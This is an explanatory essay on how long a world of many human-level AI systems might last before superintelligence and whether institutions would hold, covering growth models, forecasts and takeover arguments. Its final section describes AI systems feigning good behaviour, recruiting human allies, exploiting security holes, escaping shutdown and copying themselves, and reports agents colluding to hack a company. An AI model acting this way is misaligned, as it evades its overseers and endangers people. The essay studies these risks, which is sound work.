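# Many human-level AI systems and fast AI research: could the world stay stable before superintelligence?

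## The question and its terms

A human-level AI system can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. A superintelligence is far better than the best people at practically every intellectual task. There may be a stage between the two in which AI systems match human experts without far surpassing them. Researchers disagree about how long that stage would last and whether governments, companies and armies would keep working normally during it.

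Much of the disagreement is about what a company could do with such a system. The leading developers want to automate their own research, and OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. A developer with a system about as good as its own staff could run many copies of it at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer has enough computers to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's do. Such companies now employ thousands. The developer could assign the whole automated workforce to building the next system, which might be better still.

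### Models, compute and copies

A modern AI system is built around a model, which is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer's computers run text, code and other data through the model, or give it problems to attempt, and repeatedly adjust the numbers slightly to improve the output. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Running the finished model on a task doesn't change the numbers and takes far less computing power than training. Computing power is called compute, and companies use it to train models, run them and test research ideas. All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so more of one means less of the others.

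A company therefore pays for training once and can start as many copies as its chips can run. Anyone else who obtains the file can do the same. Developers of the strongest models keep theirs private, but others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall these models once they are released. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, the first company to build a human-level system would not be the only one with such a system for long.

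Human researchers take much longer to produce. According to Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, a child needs nine months of gestation and then two or even three decades before it can do productive work, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. Copying a digital mind requires only access to the hardware. Every copy also has the skills that the developer trained into the model, so a firm does not have to teach each one separately, as it would with ten thousand human engineers learning a new method.

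Digital workers also need no sleep, and Sotala points out that a designer need not build boredom or fatigue into an AI. Their speed is adjustable within the limits of the chips, and even a small increase adds up, since a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than an extra month of work in a year. Hardware limits their number, while a human population depends on things like food and medicine. An automated workforce could therefore reach its full size almost at once. After that, it would grow only as the owner bought more chips or found ways to run each copy on fewer.

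Sotala was writing about hypothetical minds, including scanned human brains, and today's AI systems are not as capable as a research staff. But some researchers already run several AI agents at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Running time shows little about how good the work was.

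### More workers, faster workers, better workers

A company can expand its automated workforce in three ways, which people often conflate when arguing about AI progress. It can run more copies of the same system. It can make each copy faster, so that a week's thinking takes a day. Or it can build better systems, which can find ideas that the earlier ones would have missed no matter how many copies ran or how long they had.

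The distinction is old in this literature. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) separates an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, from a speed explosion, in which each generation designs faster hardware for itself. He credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with discussing a third possibility in 1985, a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a similar division, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises as speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster, collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

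More workers help most when a job divides into parts that people can do side by side. They may help very little when the job needs one unusual idea. Chan and colleagues allow that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace a single genius. Bostrom's collective category also makes the upper limit of the human-level stage unclear, because a million well-organised copies might together outdo any human institution even if no single copy outdid a good scientist. The dispute is about what happens while individual systems are still at human level, so "superintelligence" below refers to single systems.

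Calculated growth is most dramatic when the workers themselves get faster. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of research, and AI systems running on those same computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, when speed would in theory have passed every finite level. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this well short of infinity, though perhaps far beyond human speeds. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, adds that if everything in a society of software minds sped up uniformly, its members might notice nothing. People outside it would notice, including the legislators, regulators and officers who would have to respond at human speed.

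Much recent mathematical work on AI progress models growth in the number of AI workers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that several models start with an AI that does research as well as a person and then track how efficiently it runs. Doubling the efficiency allows twice as many copies to run on the same chips. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the same systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. This simplification is convenient for studying the human-level stage because it isolates the effect of copying. It leaves open how a larger number of equally able researchers would produce a system much more capable than any of them.

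### Why "human-level" fits badly

Chalmers distinguished three grades of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Writers use the labels differently (Hutter calls AI+ "super-intelligence"), so two people who both predict superintelligence soon may be predicting quite different things. Chalmers also assumed, for simplicity, that any two systems can be compared on a single measure, and admitted that someone might reject this assumption.

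The systems of December 2026 fit that assumption poorly. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which almost no human could do. Yet Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. Performance is also uneven across OpenAI's routine work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents succeed at most checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. The title of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes this unevenness well. The Rundown AI describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment.

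Human-level AI is therefore a loose name for systems that are strong at some tasks and weak at others, and there may never be a date on which everyone agrees that it has arrived. A narrower threshold, full automation of AI research, is more useful for the question of speed. It is the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research without human labour. Chan and colleagues expect that AI research may well reach this point before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, promises a large competitive advantage, and takes place in companies that know their own workflows better than anyone else's. AI research could then run without people while AI systems were still poor at plumbing or running a hospital.

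The gaps make it harder to predict how long the human-level stage would last and how dangerous it would be. A few persistent weaknesses could delay full automation for years. Chan and colleagues note that society would also have more time to respond if systems became superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before they became superhuman in general. But large numbers of systems that were superb at breaking into computers would be dangerous even if they were mediocre at choosing research projects.

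### Duration and resilience

People who ask whether such a world would be stable may be asking about its duration or its resilience. Duration is how long the world stays at the human-level stage before superintelligence. Resilience is whether institutions, deterrence between states and human control over AI keep working during that stage.

A world can have duration without resilience, or resilience without duration. In the first case, AI might stay at about human level for twenty years, but in the second year a military faction uses thousands of copies to staff the ministries and the police, and takes over the state. In the second case, superintelligence might arrive eight months after the first automated researcher, but until then the courts sit, the power stays on, no state attacks another and the developers can still switch their systems off. What the superintelligence does afterwards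 is a separate question.

A longer human-level stage gives people more time to build defences and change laws, but also more time to make a serious mistake. A long stage also may not be calm. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on the blog Cold Takes, draws on a thought experiment in which the ability to copy people lets an economy that used to double every few decades double every year or even every month. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier modelled an economy in which computers run scanned human brains as skilled labour, and found that output would double on the order of months. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, stresses that Hanson's model contains no agent smarter than an existing human. In such an economy, the human-level stage could last through several doublings of output, and that growth would strain jobs, law and the balance of power.

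### From Good's machine to the automated researcher

The idea that machine intelligence might advance quickly goes back at least to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good described a particular mechanism in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people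 how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition, though Vinge (1993) quotes it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Good's reasoning starts from a machine already well beyond people, so it gives no direct guidance on how long a world of merely human-level machines would last. Chalmers tried to address this with explicit steps from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++, each coming "soon after" the one before unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate halt prevented it. By "soon after" he meant within decades, so his argument allows the human-level stage to last that long, though he thought years would not be an unreasonable guess.

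Later work put the starting point earlier, since research could speed up well before any machine surpasses its designers, as machines take over part of the labour. Ord accordingly defines recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon run out. Yudkowsky had asked in 2013 whether the loop would speed up or run out, which he treated as a quantitative question, and described three positions across the range of answers. In a "fizzle", the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only slightly more than one. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. In an "explosion", an AI immediately uses its gains to improve its own design, and its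 growth far exceeds human rates. The fizzle and the combustion both leave room for a long human-level stage, but only the combustion involves rapid change during it.

### Three views and where they part

Present opinion about the human-level stage falls roughly into three views:

- Copies of human-level researchers would improve AI so quickly that superintelligence would follow within months or a few years.
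- Human-level systems are dangerous in large numbers even if superintelligence never comes, because they could overwhelm institutions, upset the balance between states or escape human control.
- Research would meet real limits, defenders and institutions would use the same tools, and the world could adjust to a stage that lasts.

A person can hold the first two views together, and many of those most worried about AI do. The third view responds to both, and one half of it could be true without the other, since research might slow down in a world that was becoming unstable anyway. People who hold these views disagree mainly on the following points.

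- How many automated researchers can usefully work at once before they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.
- Whether limited compute, slow training runs and tasks that AI cannot yet do hold research back even when labour is plentiful.
- How much AI has already sped up research inside the companies that build it.
- Whether fast progress would be a steady climb or come in jumps, meaning rises in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date.
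- Whether AI gives more help to attackers or to defenders, in computer networks and in biology.
- Whether fear of falling behind would push a state to strike first, or a small group with privileged access would try to seize power.
- Whether many AI systems would check one another, or fail together and perhaps cooperate against the people in charge of them.

Duration depends mostly on the points about research, and resilience mostly on those about attack, rivalry and control. Jumps affect both, since a large one would shorten the stage and give institutions less warning.

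## The case for runaway progress from copied researchers

The argument for a short human-level stage starts with a developer building an AI system that can do all of the developer's research. These automated researchers improve the software they run on, so the same chips can support more or better researchers, who improve the software again. This would be a software-driven intelligence explosion if it packed years of progress into months or less on roughly the same hardware. A better training method can be used almost as soon as it is found, without the years-long wait for better chips to reach data centres in large numbers.

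### A workforce of millions

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. Chan and colleagues reach their figure of at least millions of automated researchers by dividing the number of tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number a model uses to do a day's research. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. They base the tokens needed for a day's research on a set of AI research tasks, where models generated an average of about 5 × 10^5 (500,000) tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

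10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow that the number of tokens per day of research could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate depends on today's running costs, and an expert-level system might cost much more to run, for instance if it needed far longer chains of reasoning to reach that level. OpenAI would also have to take chips away from its customers, since the ten trillion tokens are everything it can generate. But even if each day of research took a hundred times as many tokens, OpenAI could still run 200,000 automated researchers, many times its human research staff. It is much less clear how many of them could do useful work at the same time.

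The workforce would also grow as AI systems became more efficient. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and much of the fall came from better software. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, but Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply an automated workforce by that much within months or years.

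### The feedback model

A large workforce makes research faster, but research won't necessarily keep getting faster, because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists who study innovation have an equation for these two opposing effects, and most work on the intelligence explosion uses it.

Let A stand for the quality of AI software. One way to measure A is by the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so if this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, A has tripled. Let E stand for the amount of effective research labour. Ignoring limits on compute and data, the equation is:

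dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly that speed responds to more labour at one time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.7, doubling them raises it by only about 62%, because some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A to get the growth rate:

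(1/A) × dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ

With a fixed staff, a positive β means that growth slows as software gets better. Human research has avoided this slowdown by hiring.

Full automation ties the amount of labour to the quality of the software. Suppose A measures how efficiently finished models run. As in Ord's labour explosion, the number of automated researchers then rises in proportion to A, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

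dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

As software improves, the growth rate now rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant (steady exponential progress) if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1. When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling of its quality takes longer than the one before.

A could instead measure how efficiently developers train models. If a developer learns to train its current system with a tenth of the compute, it can still use the full amount and get a system as good as one that would previously have needed ten times as much. Human-level researchers could in this way build a system more capable than any of them. The equation E = kA then also assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains in training efficiency, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable".

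### Two worked examples

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone need to double training efficiency. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each one takes about 76% as long as the last. The pace of progress has increased tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take:

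4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. As in Chalmers's series of ever shorter doublings, all later doublings would fit into a finite time, here roughly the next two months. The model must fail before then, but it can't be used to predict when.

Now take λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, so that r is 0.7. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), and so takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. Nine doublings take:

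4.5 × (1.23^9 − 1) ÷ (1.23 − 1) ≈ 107 months

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 10 months |
| Ninth doubling | about 2 weeks | 2 years |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 107 months |

In both cases, software becomes 512 times better, but this takes less than a year and a half in one and almost nine years in the other. Both start at the same pace, so today's rate of progress alone isn't enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

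Both examples also start at the pace of today's human-led research, but a developer that had just gained millions of researchers would presumably start faster. If it started eight times faster, nine doublings would take about two months in the first case and about thirteen months in the second. An r below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a long human-level stage, because a big enough initial speed-up could carry AI a long way before the slowdown mattered much.

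### Estimating r from past research

The best evidence on r comes from comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software has improved at a steady rate, the boost from extra labour must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This means λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software quality, and r is therefore the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of labour.

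Eth and Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, one estimate of the doubling time for training efficiency was 8 months, with a range from 5 to 14. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1. They also cite an analysis of computer algorithms of all kinds, in which close to half of the algorithm families had practically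 no efficiency gains over several decades, so fast improvement isn't guaranteed in every field of software.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, using the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields run from about 0.7 to 2.1 and from about 0.4 to 2.7, so they are consistent with either explosive growth or a fairly quick fade.

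Counting papers is a crude measure of research effort. A count of language papers, for example, misses the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers since late 2022. Compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85, while software efficiency grew at about 1.1. If compute gets two thirds of the weight and staff one third, roughly their shares of research spending, inputs grew at about 1.15 and r comes out just below 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also show that allowing for a fixed supply of compute could bring all their estimates below 1.

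The λ of 1.40 in the first worked example is the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6. Across a whole field, λ should be at or below 1 because the extra people should duplicate some work, even though teams can sometimes do things that individuals cannot. Ho and Whitfill call such a value unrealistic. They had only an average growth rate for software in each field, which can help estimate the ratio of λ to β but is of very little use for estimating either one separately. They hope that the ratio is still sound.

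If it is, the problem affects the speed of an explosion more than whether one happens. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both to λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505 leaves r unchanged at 1.39. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace takes 17 doublings, or about 32 months. Software would also have to improve about 130,000-fold instead of a few hundred-fold, and it might reach a limit first. The 17-month figure is therefore best read as the fast end of what an r of 1.4 would imply from today's starting pace.

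### Simulating the explosion

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden added an upper limit and an initial jump to the equation. They ran many simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges they considered plausible. The simulations start with a system that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and hold compute constant from then on. They have four main inputs.

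- The initial speed-up in software progress ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They based this partly on small surveys of AI researchers, which implied speed-ups of between 10 and 28 times, and chose lower numbers to be cautious.
- The returns to research effort range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This is r after a reduction for the fact that experimental compute stays fixed.
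- The distance to the limits of software ranges from 6 to 16 factors of ten in training efficiency. They started from a rough estimate that a person learns over a lifetime with a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train such a system, and then listed ways to improve on human learning.
- The response of progress to a doubling of parallel labour ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. At the median, twice as many researchers make progress about 23% faster.

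In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate took place within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. Within four months, the figures were about 40% and 10%. Adding the time needed to train each new generation of models hardly changed these results.

Davidson and Houlden point out that it took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Starting from systems that match the best human researchers, they expect three more years' worth of progress to produce AI that is far beyond people in many fields. They also cite an estimate that six years' worth might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast.

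The headline results would be almost the same without the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing compute. With compute fixed, three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to improve at six times its recent pace, and ten years of progress requires twenty times. The range they chose for the initial speed-up already puts about 60% of the probability above six times and 17% above twenty. The loop makes more difference over short periods. Without it, the same range would give three years of progress in four months a probability of about 20%, compared with about 40% in the simulations. The 60% figure therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up, which is based on surveys and rough calculations.

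The estimate of returns also depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden began with a measured value for computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from the record in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes systems more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
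| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Earlier systems would already have found the easier improvements | 1.2 |

Each adjustment has a reason, but the estimate rises to 4 before falling to 1.2, which is close to the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They are more confident that progress could easily be three times faster over a year, and that it would not be thirty times faster without a completely new approach to AI.

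### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

The best-known account of a short human-level stage is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the scenario's speed in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027. This is a system that could do all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. They then estimated how many years people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, and how much AI would speed up the work.

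| Milestone | Median date in the 2025 forecast | Speed of software progress compared with humans alone | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | About 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best person but faster | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than the best person | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
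| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

At 250 times the human pace, 95 years of research takes less than five months, and the pace keeps rising as the systems improve. The speedup starts fairly small. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster, but they expected research overall to go only five times faster because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

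The estimates were also very uncertain. The 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and the 95 years of human work in the table could have been anything from 2.4 years to a million. According to a note added in December 2025, the forecast relied substantially on intuition because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model centres on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It estimates whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating after AI had taken over all the research. With the old model's median inputs, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case,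 improvements in taste alone make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before, so an explosion driven only by taste would fade. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling still took less time than the last. The model also includes growth in compute, which can carry progress on to superintelligence where taste alone would not.

After adjusting the model's output for things it left out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full coding automation and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he gave a median of two years and a 20% chance that it would take about ten years or longer. The original median was about one year, though it was measured from a slightly more advanced coding system. Two years is still very short for law or diplomacy, but the slower part of his distribution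 now includes something like the long stage that sceptics expect.

The expected starting date has moved in both directions. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier one had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had brought his median forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier and estimated that events were unfolding at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. It also lowered the probability of very fast transitions, because the simulated takeoff slowed once the group included the time needed to train a new AI model before anyone could benefit from a better method. These latest forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a government-imposed pause or a cautious developer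 would lengthen the stage before superintelligence.

### Can more copies replace better minds?

Most of these calculations convert progress into extra workers, but extra workers may not be what matters. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably do little for AI research.

Davidson agrees that much of the progress would come from better minds, but he replies that the model can include them by taking small steps. He asks how many extra researchers of the present kind would be as useful as making all the existing ones slightly more able. If one step up in ability is worth three times as many researchers, and tripling the number makes research 1.5 times as fast, six such steps would make it about 11 times as fast. The calculation requires only that each further step in ability continues to make research 1.5 times as fast. The workforce would have grown 729-fold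 on paper, but 729 times as many ordinary researchers wouldn't have to be able to produce the same result.

That is a sensible way to count, but the assumption has to hold for systems better than the best human researchers, for which there are no data. The result also depends heavily on it. Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of training efficiency as worth two doublings of the workforce, a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. If one doubling of efficiency were worth only one doubling of the workforce, their chain of adjustments would end at about 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

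The objection could also support a fast explosion. The first system to surpass every human might easily find many ideas that no one before it could see, in which case estimates of r based on past research would be too low. The AI Futures Project tried to measure quality more directly by modelling research taste, which it regards as a more natural unit than numbers of workers. Its central result was slower than its earlier model's. So counting better minds instead of more copies doesn't by itself show whether the estimate should rise or fall.

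### Elaborate models and thin data

A more general complaint is that these models are too complex for the evidence available. The basic equation came from the study of whole economies, where research staff and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion the workforce would grow by factors of ten within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so an infinite workforce would produce infinite progress instantly. Ho and Whitfill object that researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish.

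The historical data are also hard to interpret. AI software improved while compute was growing very quickly, and some improvements, including the Transformer, are worth much more at large scale. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may therefore credit software with gains that came from extra compute, which would make r too high. But most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make r too low. Nobody knows the size of either error. The data also constrain the models only loosely. The parameter β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1.01 in Chan and colleagues' example and 0.25 in the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulations. Some of this fourfold difference arises because the two projects measure software quality in different units.

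Forecasts built this way can also change a lot without new evidence. The AI Futures Project reports that improvements to its modelling moved its 2025 forecasts more than new evidence did. Its earlier model of progress toward automated coding didn't properly account for diminishing returns, an assumption its makers hadn't noticed they were making. The model also incorrectly interpolated the speed-ups between the present and full coding automation.

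The modellers argue that anyone with an opinion about the human-level stage is making guesses of this kind, and that writing them down lets other people find the mistakes. This seems right, and the modellers have corrected several of their own mistakes this way. The models also help show which quantities matter most, especially the size of the initial speed-up and whether r is above 1. They give reason to treat rapid acceleration as a serious possibility, but the evidence behind them is too weak to choose between the 17 months and the 107 months in the two worked examples.

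Ho and Whitfill think there is little left to learn from the existing records and researchers should run experiments instead. A laboratory could test how much of the improvement in software comes from better training data, or whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The most informative tests would have to be about as large as the biggest training runs, and only a handful of organisations have enough compute to do them.

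## The case that human-level systems are dangerous in large numbers

Even if AI research runs into steeply diminishing returns and superintelligence never arrives, developers could put millions of human-level systems to work. Some writers think this alone could be more than the world can handle. A large number of AI systems could overpower people if they shared an aim. AI could also help people create threats faster than anyone can counter them. And a careful developer may not be able to keep the world safe if a careless one will soon have the same technology.

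These arguments are strongest together. An AI workforce as large as a country's could appear within a year or so and work day and night, while courts, armies and vaccine factories still moved at human speed. Safeguards against an AI revolt might do little against a terrorist with an obedient AI, and safeguards against both would not stop a reckless company from building a more dangerous system.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

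Holden Karnofsky set out the argument about population in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Others had imagined a superintelligence that could outwit everyone and invent overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky argued that human-level systems could also defeat humanity, by which he meant that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument has five premises:

1. Training a system takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trains it can run an enormous number of copies.
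2. Each copy can do whatever a skilled person can do while working remotely at a computer. No copy has to be a genius.
3. The copies can earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so their numbers and wealth grow.
4. The copies share an aim that requires taking power from people, and they coordinate to achieve it.
5. They can find somewhere to run where people can't switch them off.

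Karnofsky compares the result to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

He took his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute that such a system would need. He supposed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and need 10^14 operations a second to run. The compute used for training could then run the system for:

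10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for 300 million copies to run for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. A developer that spent its whole budget renting chips for the training run couldn't start all these copies immediately. But once it showed the system worked, it could probably raise the same amount again.

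Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million automated researchers, which is much lower than Karnofsky's figure. They also use a different unit, counting one researcher for every eight hours of human work that the chips can do in a day, whereas Karnofsky counts copies that run without a break.

| | Cold Takes (Karnofsky) | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available | As much as it took to train the system, spread over a year | OpenAI's present capacity for running models |
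| Population | 300 million | 20 million (range 2 million to 200 million) |
| Human working time per day for each one | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| Equivalent number of eight-hour workers | 900 million | 20 million |

On the same basis, Karnofsky's population is about 45 times larger, mainly because he assumed an enormous training run. If a human-level system took 10^27 operations to train and as much computing power to run as he assumed, the same calculation would give only 300,000 copies. Chan and colleagues instead start from what one company can already run.

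Twenty million experts would still outnumber the US armed forces several times over, but they would equal only about 0.4% of the world's working-age population. On present estimates, the first developer's copies would initially be far fewer than humans. They might multiply quickly, since the 100-fold growth that Chan and colleagues expect within months or years would turn 20 million into 2 billion. The argument can therefore hold even if the starting number is far off. It depends much more on whether the copies would share an aim and whether people could still switch them off.

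### The shared aim and the off switch

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that AI systems would turn against people, and left the reasons they might do so for later essays. His argument is about how much damage a united population of AI systems could do, and he gives no probability that one would exist.

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so a flaw in one is likely to be a flaw in all of them. Ord adds that when AI systems build their successors, a single unaligned system (one whose goals conflict with its developers') could deliberately corrupt every later one. Agents can also cooperate when their developers don't want them to. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. On the other hand, systems from different companies might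 have different goals, and even a small difference could break up an alliance.

A common objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single group of systems could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replied, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." But that is true only if the systems side with each other against their owners. If they don't, what matters is the largest group that would act together, which could be much smaller than the total.

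An obvious defence is to cut the power to the data centres. Karnofsky agreed that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but suggested several ways around it. They could behave well while companies spread them through the economy, and recruit human allies with money, threats or promises. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. Systems inside a company might exploit security holes to appear to be doing their assigned work. The AI systems would eventually need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run safely, make plans and build equipment. Governments might hesitate to attack it if it had enough weapons or human supporters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

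Keeping the number of copies small might not remove the danger. If people used only a tiny share of the world's chips for human-level AI, the rest would be available to any system that escaped. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system could break into some servers, copy itself, earn money and rent more servers. If a few companies hold most of the chips, a compromised system inside one of them could gain a lot of compute at once, but people would also have fewer places to guard or shut down.

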